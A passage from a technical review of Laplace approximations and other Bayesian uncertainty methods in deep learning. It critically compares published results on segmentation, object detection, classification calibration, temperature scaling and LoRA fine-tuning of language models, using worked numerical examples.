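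Pixel variance, mutual information and expected pairwise KL divergence all measure disagreement between the sampled networks, but they weight it differently. For small disagreements, a pixel's mutual information is roughly its variance divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the average probability. Mutual information therefore gives more weight than variance does to disagreements where the networks are confident.

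For example, suppose two networks give one pixel probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and another pixel 0.01 and 0.05. The variance is about six times larger at the first pixel (0.0025 against 0.0004), but the mutual information is larger at the second (0.0075 against 0.0050). Ranking images by variance could therefore put one with a long, uncertain outline above one with slight disagreement between the networks across the background, and ranking by mutual information could reverse that order.

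Expected pairwise KL divergence is undefined for a plain U-Net, which predicts a single value for each pixel instead of a distribution. The average for this measure therefore covers only six of the nine models, which makes the comparison between measures slightly unfair.

Zepf and colleagues found that mutual information was the weakest of the three measures. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), whose *ValUES* evaluation framework Zepf and colleagues followed, found that epistemic measures, mainly mutual information, were consistently above average at detecting unfamiliar images. The two results are compatible because Kahl and colleagues compared mutual information with entropies, not with the other two measures.

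Pixel variance and mutual information also need a rule for combining the pixel values into one number per image. Zepf and colleagues tried two, the sum over the image and the highest sum in any 10 × 10 patch, and averaged their main results over both. Suppose each pixel on a lesion's border has an uncertainty of 0.1 and all others have none. The sum over the image is then about 31 for a lesion with a radius of 50 pixels and about 6 for one with a radius of 10, while the highest patch sum is about 1 for both.

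Kahl and colleagues found that the sum tracks object size when an image contains only one object, so they used it only for street scenes. Zepf and colleagues used it for lesions, prostates and tumours, so their AUROCs may partly measure size. On healthy skin, this would push the scores in the wrong direction.

Christensen and colleagues divide the total by the length of the predicted border, which would give the two lesions the same score. Of the rules they tried on lung nodules, this one worked best, and averaging only the pixels above a threshold worked worst. The choice of rule mattered less on their other two datasets. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes another approach, which measures the overlap between pairs of predicted masks and so needs no pixel scores. *Better than Average* (2026) reports that accounting for the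 positions of the uncertain pixels improves results further.

### Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart

In theory, epistemic measures should detect unfamiliar images much better than aleatoric ones. Zepf and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well and concluded that they are still strongly correlated.

Equal AUROCs are weak evidence for that. Suppose one measure gives two familiar images scores of 0.1 and 0.5 and two unfamiliar ones 0.4 and 0.9, while another gives the same images 0.5, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4. Both measures have an AUROC of 0.75, but the correlation between their scores is −0.25. The result could also occur when the measures work as intended. Noise and blur make an outline more ambiguous, so a good aleatoric measure should rise on images with these artefacts.

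Better evidence comes from datasets where several experts outlined the same images, because their disagreement directly measures ambiguity. Kahl and colleagues first tested uncertainty measures on artificial images of spheres and cubes with blurred edges, where only the aleatoric measures matched the simulated disagreement. On real CT scans of lung nodules, epistemic measures often matched the experts' disagreement about as well as aleatoric measures did. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty was more useful when the training data contained more ambiguity, presumably because familiar images then have high total uncertainty too.

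Christensen and colleagues point to one possible cause, which is that epistemic uncertainty adds little to the total. In every model they tested with an epistemic component, the average epistemic uncertainty was less than a fifth of the aleatoric uncertainty. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant before adding it to the aleatoric part did not help. They did not test a Laplace approximation, but counting every pixel as independent evidence would shrink its epistemic part in the same way.

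### What the reviewers questioned

The conference published three reviews of the paper, along with a reply from Zepf and colleagues. Two reviewers leaned towards acceptance, and the third leaned against it, mainly because a very similar preprint had been public for over a year.

One reviewer asked why the thresholds were 5% and 10%. Zepf and colleagues answered that these give an intuition for how sensitive each method is, and that statistical tests could provide more meaningful thresholds in future. The reviewer was right to question the thresholds, because a difference in averages doesn't show how much the scores overlap. If familiar images score 100 on average and unfamiliar ones 110, the method gets the 10% tick however widely the scores vary. But assuming normal distributions, the AUROC is 0.92 when both groups have a standard deviation of 5, and only 0.56 when it is 50.

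Another reviewer objected that the experiments covered only a U-Net. The reply, which offered no experiment, was that a different architecture was unlikely to change the conclusions much. Later results from Smith and Ferrie make this doubtful. They changed the dataset and the backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) separately, and found that either change could have "cascading effects on uncertainty performance".

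The same reviewer wanted more baselines, including test-time augmentation, which runs the network on altered copies of an image and compares the predictions. Zepf and colleagues treated the method as a way of modelling ambiguity, and replied that adding it would not change the Laplace results. But Kahl and colleagues had found that it behaves like an *epistemic* method, close to ensembles and often better than dropout. It would have been a useful baseline, and unlike the Laplace approximation, it doesn't require computing curvature.

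### Fetal ultrasound

Müller and colleagues ran the most direct outside test, comparing their L-FUSION system with a dropout U-Net and the Laplace U-Net of Zepf and colleagues. Their unfamiliar images showed heads with artificially deformed skulls and hearts with a congenital defect. The table gives the AUROC for each network's best-performing uncertainty measure.

| Images | Dropout U-Net | Laplace U-Net |
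|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Hearts, not aligned | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Hearts, aligned to the thorax | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Hearts, aligned to the heart | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Head clips | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Heart clips, not aligned | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Heart clips, aligned to the heart | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Laplace U-Net never beat dropout. With only 92 normal and 193 abnormal heart images, an AUROC of 0.56 has a standard error of about 0.04 and is hard to distinguish from guessing. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results also inflates both networks' scores.

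The Laplace U-Net produced less accurate masks of heads than the dropout U-Net, with a Dice overlap of 85% against 94%, which could explain some of the gap in AUROC. But on hearts aligned to the thorax, its AUROC was still lower even though its masks were slightly better, at 61% against 60%.

L-FUSION produced the best head masks, with an overlap of 95.5%. Its Laplace part was no better at detection, with an AUROC of 0.55 on heart images aligned to the heart. Müller and colleagues raised this to as much as 0.82 by adding a dropout network and multiplying the variance of the log-odds by their entropy. However, the dropout U-Net reached 0.85 on the same images with the same multiplication but no Laplace approximation. Combining Laplace and dropout did help on the head clips, with an AUROC of up to 0.99, compared with 0.82 for the dropout U-Net alone.

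### Object detection

Zhang and colleagues tested Laplace approximations on a driving system that places boxes around objects. They called a box uncertain if its uncertainty was above average. They reported that their fast linearized method marked 40% of the inaccurate boxes as uncertain, compared with 14% for exact linearization and 9% for dropout.

A method can catch more inaccurate boxes simply by marking more boxes, so this result may not be as clear an improvement as it looks. Their three published scores are enough to calculate how many boxes each method marked in total.

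| Method | Share of all boxes marked uncertain | Share of inaccurate boxes marked uncertain | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 6% | 9% | 0.5 s |
| Exact linearization | 31% | 14% | 10.6 s |
| Fast linearization | 36% | 40% | 0.5 s |

Marking 36% of the boxes at random would catch about 36% of the inaccurate ones, so the fast method was barely better than chance. Exact linearization was worse than chance. Dropout marked few boxes, but a larger share of them were inaccurate. These results used curvature for the final layer only. With curvature for the whole network, the fast method marked about 25% of all boxes and 33% of the inaccurate ones, which is a more useful signal.

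Part of the problem may be the step size ε, which the fast method divides the change in the output by. Zhang and colleagues chose ε = 10⁻⁷ because it identified far more inaccurate boxes than ε = 10⁻³, which identified 1%. If both values were small enough for the approximation to hold, the results should have been similar. In 32-bit arithmetic, a coordinate of 50 metres can change only in increments of about 3.8 micrometres, and dividing one increment by 10⁻⁷ gives about 38 metres. Much of the reported uncertainty could therefore be rounding error.

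### Ensembles and dropout

Benchmarks of other methods provide a baseline for Laplace approximations. Kahl and colleagues found that ensembles were the most robust choice across several tasks, including detecting unfamiliar images and finding bad masks. Test-time augmentation was often an adequate substitute and took less computation.

Christensen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. They ranked their 19 combinations from 1 (best) to 19 on calibration, detecting unfamiliar images and matching expert disagreement, then averaged the ranks. The table shows the results for an ordinary U-Net trained with cross-entropy.

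| Source of epistemic uncertainty | Lung nodules | Throat tumours | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Dropout | 10.5 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| SWAG | 9.3 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| SWAG, diagonal only | 11.1 | 5.9 | 8.9 |

SWAG is the method here most similar to a Laplace approximation, since it also puts a Gaussian over the weights of one trained network. Dropping the covariances made it a little worse on all three datasets, which is weak evidence that diagonal Laplace approximations may suffer too. Adding a separate model of ambiguity, as Laplacian Segmentation Networks do, brought no general benefit. The stochastic segmentation network with an ensemble ranked below the plain ensemble on every dataset.

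*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) found that deep ensembles did best on most measures, though not on calibration, for a U-Net trained on driving scenes. Sampling helps less reliably with larger networks. Smith and Ferrie tested dropout, test-time augmentation and earlier video frames on Mask2Former, a transformer-based segmentation network, with three backbones. They found no repeatable improvement over running the network once for any combination of dataset and backbone. Some settings improved the detection of unfamiliar objects by more than 10%, but others made the uncertainties worse. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) covers dropout, partial ensembles, test-time augmentation and evidential learning (which trains the network to output a distribution over class probabilities), but it again leaves out Laplace approximations.

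### Are the pixel probabilities calibrated?

Detecting unfamiliar images is a different task from giving calibrated probabilities. A network could be right about only 80% of the edge pixels it gives a probability of 99%, and still have a perfect AUROC because its uncertainty is higher on every unfamiliar image than on any familiar one. Neither Zepf and colleagues nor Müller and colleagues report a calibration error. Müller and colleagues use the term "OOD-Calibration", but it refers to the multiplication that raises the AUROC.

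Brouwers and colleagues came closest to answering this question. They compared last-layer Laplace on SAM 2 with test-time augmentation, shifted user prompts and a separately trained variance network, on eight datasets with over 23,000 images. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, was similarly low for all four methods. But a low Brier score doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated, because it depends on both calibration and how well the network distinguishes object from background.

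Of the four methods compared, the Laplace uncertainties correlated most strongly with the size of the error at each pixel. Some correlation is almost guaranteed, because if a pixel's probability p is calibrated, its expected error is 2p(1 − p), which, like the entropy, is largest at p = 0.5. A useful comparison would be with the entropy of SAM 2's own probabilities, which was not included.

Brouwers and colleagues also fed the uncertainty map back into SAM 2 to improve its masks. On images of shadows, the overlap with the correct mask rose from 65.7% to 67.7%, but replacing the map with a constant raised it to 67.9%. The gain seems to have come from averaging the sampled networks' predictions and from the added fusion layer, not from knowing which pixels were uncertain.

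The missing measurement has already been made for other methods and isn't difficult. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) reported the expected calibration error of ensembles and dropout on street scenes, and found that it fell sharply as the ensemble grew and then levelled off. A test of a Laplace approximation would also need to include unfamiliar images. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* sets uncertainty thresholds on labelled images to keep the error rate among accepted pixels below a chosen limit, and finds that this control weakens on images from a different dataset.

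## How well calibrated are Laplace approximations in classification and in larger models?

Laplace approximations usually make an overconfident classifier less confident, which often improves its calibration. They are much less helpful for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction that divides every score by one tuned number, seems to improve calibration about as much, although Laplace may be slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images. In an independent benchmark, the results varied widely between datasets. There is little evidence yet from large language models.

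### Confidence far from the training data

A classifier with ReLU activations assigns a probability near 1 to one class when the input is far enough from the training data. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. As an input moves away from the origin in a straight line, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the highest score and the next grows linearly with distance, so the highest probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that this happens in almost every direction.

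Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian over the weights can stop this rise, even if it covers only the last layer. With two classes, an input with final features φ has log-odds with mean μᵀφ and variance φᵀΣφ, where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the last-layer weights. The probit approximation then gives a confidence of σ(|z|), with

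z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

Far from the origin, the features grow in proportion to the distance. The numerator and denominator of z both grow at that rate, so z levels off.

The table shows this for a single feature whose weight has a mean of 1.

| Feature value | Trained network | Laplace, standard deviation 2 | Laplace, standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 65.1% | 73.1% |
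| 10 | 99.995% | 68.9% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 100% | 69.0% | 99.99999% |

In both Laplace columns the confidence has a limit below 100%, as the theorem guarantees, but in the last column the limit is so close to 100% that it makes no practical difference. In general, the limit is at most σ(‖μ‖/√(πv/8)), where v is the smallest variance of the last-layer weights in any direction. More training data reduces v, which moves this bound closer to 100%.

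Treating pixels as independent further weakens the limit on confidence. In the earlier segmentation example with λ = 6,554, no weight's variance can exceed 0.00015. If the mean log-odds rise by 0.1 for each unit of feature length, confidence levels off only above 99.999%.

The theorem covers only two-class problems, and only inputs far from the training data. Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image of an unfamiliar object can't be arbitrarily far from the training images and may be close to them.

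Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with more classes, on images of random noise with the pixel values multiplied by 2,000. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, last-layer Laplace cut the mean confidence on this noise from 98.7% to 17.4% and raised the AUROC from 0.109 to 1.000. For a digit classifier, it only cut the confidence from 100.0% to 99.9%, and the AUROC was 0.096. An AUROC this low means the network was nearly always more confident about the noise than about real digits. KFAC over all the layers gave an AUROC of 0.973 on the same test, so the last layer alone isn't always enough. The tests favoured Laplace because the researchers had tuned the prior variance on noise images.

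### Lower confidence with the same ranking

In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues compared Laplace approximations with several other methods on unfamiliar images of a more ordinary kind. They trained a network with about 2.75 million weights on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, indoor and outdoor scenes, and the objects in CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over the three test sets. Both Laplace approximations in the table cover only the last layer.

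| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Laplace, full empirical Fisher | 55.7% | 0.924 |
| Variational inference | 58.8% | 0.887 |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 0.913 |
| Ensemble of five | 65.4% | 0.940 |

The second Laplace variant lowered the mean confidence by 20 percentage points but changed the AUROC by less than the standard error of 0.005. On handwritten digits, it lowered the confidence on unfamiliar images from 75.0% to 56.1%, while the AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.964.

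Confidence can fall this much without improving detection because the AUROC depends only on how the images rank. If a two-class network gives a familiar image log-odds of 4 and an unfamiliar one log-odds of 1, halving both lowers its confidence from 98% to 88% on the familiar image and from 73% to 62% on the unfamiliar one. The familiar image still ranks higher, and if the network had ranked the two wrongly, halving would not have corrected the order.

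Variational inference shows that low confidence can even go with worse detection. It had the second-lowest confidence in the table and the lowest AUROC.

The empirical Fisher variant's low confidence may partly result from an error, because the empirical Fisher tends to underestimate the curvature of a well-fitted network, which makes the variance too large. Daxberger and colleagues also chose this variant after comparing many configurations on the same three sets of unfamiliar images, so its scores may slightly overstate its performance.

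### Is it only temperature scaling?

Temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a number T before the softmax. People usually choose the T that gives the highest likelihood on validation data. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident without changing the predicted labels.

With two classes, the Laplace approximation is almost the same as temperature scaling, because the probit formula divides the log-odds by a number that grows with their variance. A variance of 4 acts like a temperature of 1.60. If every input had the same variance, the two methods would be identical. Laplace can improve how inputs are ranked by confidence only if the variance is larger for the inputs that should be uncertain. For example, a familiar image with log-odds of 2 and no variance has a confidence of 88%. An unfamiliar image with log-odds of 3 would have a confidence of 95%, but a variance of 25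 lowers this to 71%, correctly ranking it below the familiar image.

Laplace's advantage over temperature scaling is clearest far from the training data, where it can, in principle, keep confidence from approaching 100%. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant, so confidence still approaches 100% as the scores grow. The advantage is much smaller on ordinary unfamiliar images. The table shows the AUROCs that Kristiadi and colleagues measured.

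| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Trained network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits / other characters | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.920 |
| Digits / clothing | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.958 | 0.961 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 / scenes | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| House numbers / scenes | 0.955 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
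| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | 0.788 | 0.792 | 0.804 |
| CIFAR-100 / scenes | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.826 |

Laplace beat temperature scaling in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.031, so it does more than soften predictions. But the comparison somewhat favors Laplace, because the researchers tuned the temperature only on familiar images and tuned Laplace with the help of noise images, which are an example of unfamiliar data.

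Last-layer Laplace also lowered confidence more than temperature scaling did on CIFAR-10's own test images. The mean confidence was 97.1% for the trained network, 95.4% with temperature scaling and 92.8% with Laplace. If temperature scaling gave about the right confidence on these images, Laplace made the network slightly underconfident.

### Corrupted images and realistic shifts

Daxberger and colleagues also measured calibration on rotated digits and on CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage. Every Bayesian method improved on the trained network. The empirical Fisher variant of Laplace did best on the damaged images but was slightly worse calibrated than the KFAC variant on undamaged ones.

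Softening alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a network is 95% confident and 94% accurate on clean images, but 85% confident and 70% accurate on damaged ones. Lowering its confidence by 10 points everywhere shrinks the gap on damaged images from 15 points to 5, but widens the gap on clean images from 1 point to 9. This test didn't include temperature scaling, so we can't tell from it whether Laplace did more than soften the predictions.

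Daxberger and colleagues next tested last-layer Laplace on five datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the training and test data differ in realistic ways. One task is to find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, and another is to judge product reviews by new reviewers. The networks had up to about 66 million weights. They found last-layer Laplace much better calibrated than the trained network alone and "competitive with" temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on the shifted data. They plotted the scores without giving exact values.

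This is the strongest evidence that most of the improvement in calibration comes from softening. In the classification tasks, the researchers tuned a single number for each method, the temperature or the prior precision, on the same familiar validation data. Laplace can soften predictions more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so it should have done better on the shifted data, but it showed no clear advantage. The comparison with ensembles is less informative because the researchers combined whatever pretrained models were available, some of which came from different training methods, instead of training identical networks from different starting points.

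### An independent benchmark

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, ran a larger comparison on six WILDS datasets. They reported a *signed* calibration error, which is accuracy minus confidence, averaged over the groups of predictions. It is negative when the network is mostly overconfident and positive when it is mostly underconfident, whereas the ordinary error doesn't distinguish the two. In the signed error, overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another, but they found that this rarely happened.

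The performance of last-layer Laplace depended heavily on the dataset. On camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species in new locations, it was the best calibrated of the methods that use a single trained network. On satellite images with 62 types of land use, and on microscope images of cells with 1,139 genetic treatments, it was overconfident and significantly less accurate than the other methods. Drawing more samples helped only a little, so Seligmann and colleagues suspect a fundamental failure of the approximation.

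With more than two classes, averaging over the Gaussian can lower accuracy even though the Gaussian is centred on the trained weights. The predicted label can change if the highest score is also the most uncertain. In a task with 1,139 classes, many of the top scores are probably close together, which makes this more likely.

The satellite result is harder to reconcile with the earlier benchmark by Daxberger and colleagues, which used the same dataset and type of network. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Seligmann and colleagues judged each method on the region of the world where it did worst.

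They also compared each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 with those of the true posterior. As a reference they used samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that would be exact if it ran for long enough. They measured distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. For example, the distance between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 is 0.3. The trained network alone was furthest from the reference, and last-layer Laplace was only slightly closer. If the reference is right, Laplace can improve calibration without coming much closer to the correct Bayesian answer. Other researchers have questioned the reference because separate runs of the sampler agreed poorly.

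### Time and memory

The best argument for last-layer Laplace may be that it adds little memory or prediction time to the trained network. For the CIFAR-10 network, Daxberger and colleagues report that it used 12 megabytes of memory, compared with 11 for the trained network alone, 55 for an ensemble of five and 440 for SWAG. With the probit approximation, predictions took essentially no longer than with the trained network alone. SWAG took more than ten times as long because it ran the network with 30 sets of weights.

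Prediction is much slower when the Laplace approximation covers all the layers instead of only the last. Kristiadi and colleagues timed predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set at 1.2 seconds for the trained network and 1.7 seconds for last-layer Laplace. A diagonal approximation over all the weights took 100 seconds and KFAC took 151, with 20 sets of weights drawn for each. Temperature scaling is simpler than any of these, since it adds a single number and no measurable time.

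### More data and larger networks

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training set grows, but the rate is less obvious. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured this rate for linearized Laplace with a network of 50 hidden units that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. They trained the network on between 5 and 500 points, computed the full GGN, and repeated this with values of λ from 0.001 to 1. For every λ, the variance of the scores eventually fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training points.

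The formula predicts this because each training example adds to the precision, as each toss of the coin did. However, if an output depends only on flat directions, its variance stays at the prior's level.

A variance that falls as 1/N isn't necessarily correct, because copying every training example would also halve it without adding information. Rosso and colleagues measured uncertainty in larger image classifiers, mainly with dropout, ensembles and sampling. The uncertainty usually followed a power law in N, but the exponent varied with the architecture and the training method. Epistemic uncertainty rose with more data in one case, which combined dropout with a training method that favours flat regions of the loss. A Laplace approximation whose variance always falls as 1/N might therefore become overconfident in such networks, but the experiments didn't test this directly.

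The effect of network size is also unclear. When Rosso and colleagues measured epistemic uncertainty in residual networks with a variational method, it rose between the network with 11.7 million weights and the one with 60.2 million. It did not rise when they used dropout. In vision transformers with dropout, it fell slightly as the networks grew. They didn't repeat these tests with Laplace approximations.

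### Language models

Fine-tuning a large language model often leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller number of new ones. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the new weights form two thin matrices whose product is added to a large fixed matrix. A rank-8 LoRA update to a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix has 40,960 weights, compared with 6.6 million in the full matrix. Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed Laplace-LoRA to reduce the overconfidence of fine-tuned models. It fits a Laplace approximation over only the new weights.

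Rosso and colleagues applied this method to Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on increasingly large parts of two datasets, one of question pairs that may or may not share a meaning and one of science exam questions. The uncertainty did not change as the fine-tuning data grew. They suggest that the enormous amount of pretraining text had already saturated it.

But the pretraining text adds nothing directly to the Laplace precision, which is a sum over the fine-tuning examples only. The formula also gives a flat line when the prior sets nearly all of the variance. This could happen if the model is already very confident on the fine-tuning examples, because each example then adds almost no curvature. The uncertainty would then mostly reflect the choice of λ rather than what the model had learned. This would be easy to check, because doubling λ would roughly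 halve the variance of the scores.

The experiment measured how much uncertainty there was, not whether it was calibrated. Seligmann and colleagues did test calibration on text in their benchmark, using DistilBERT, a much smaller language model. Even ensembles brought no benefit on those tasks. They suspect that the ensemble members all stayed close to the same pretrained weights and so ended up at the same mode.

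### What the scores can hide

Expected calibration error depends on how predictions are grouped by confidence. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions with 85% confidence and gets 95 right, and another 100 with 95% confidence and gets 85 right. If one group covers all confidences from 80% to 100%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 90%, so the error is zero. Splitting the group at 90% raises the error to 0.10. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend reporting several measures, partly because good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour on shifted data.

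Measures of epistemic uncertainty can also be low when the network is confidently wrong. To a first approximation, the variance of a probability p is [p(1 − p)]² times the variance of its log-odds. For the same variance in log-odds, the variance of p is about 640 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, and mutual information is about 25 times smaller. An unfamiliar image that the network labels with 99% confidence can therefore score low on either measure even if its log-odds are very uncertain.

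#### Prior precision

The mean confidence also depends on λ. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for two classes, confidence falls steadily as the prior variance increases and returns to the trained network's value as the prior variance approaches zero. The same trained network can therefore produce a wide range of confidences. The drop from 76.1% to 55.7% on CIFAR-10 partly reflects the choice of λ, so AUROC is a better basis for comparing methods.

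In regression, conformal prediction can correct the overall scale of the uncertainty. The method divides the size of each prediction's error on held-out data by its Laplace standard deviation, then finds the value that 90% of these ratios fall below. If that value is 3, the interval for each new prediction extends three standard deviations either side. If all the standard deviations had been ten times smaller, the value would have been 30 and the intervals would have been the same.

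Gillis and Trappenberg explain that such intervals have guaranteed coverage on average for any underlying model, as long as the new data are interchangeable with the held-out data. Good coverage is therefore not evidence that the Laplace variances are good. Comparing the widths of the intervals, or checking coverage separately for easy and hard inputs, would be more informative. The guarantee also fails under distribution shift, where epistemic uncertainty matters most.

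#### A single mode

Ensembles can cover several modes, while Laplace covers only one. In the 2021 benchmark, ensembles were better at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.940 against at most 0.924 for Laplace. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg also rate ensembles high on both calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. They rate last-layer Laplace medium on calibration and low on detection, where "low" means near or below the trained network alone. They add that the advantage of ensembles narrows once each member is properly calibrated, so part of the benefit of ensembles may also come from softening the predictions.

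In the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, SWAG and dropout came closer to the reference than an ensemble did, although each covers only one mode, so covering several modes isn't all that matters. Last-layer Laplace did much worse than either, so its main weakness there may have been that it fixed all the earlier layers. Seligmann and colleagues also combined the two approaches by training several networks and fitting a separate approximation around each. On image tasks this was more accurate than using one network, but not always better calibrated. On the animal photographs, where a single Laplace approximation was already well calibrated, the combination was the most underconfident of all the ensembles.
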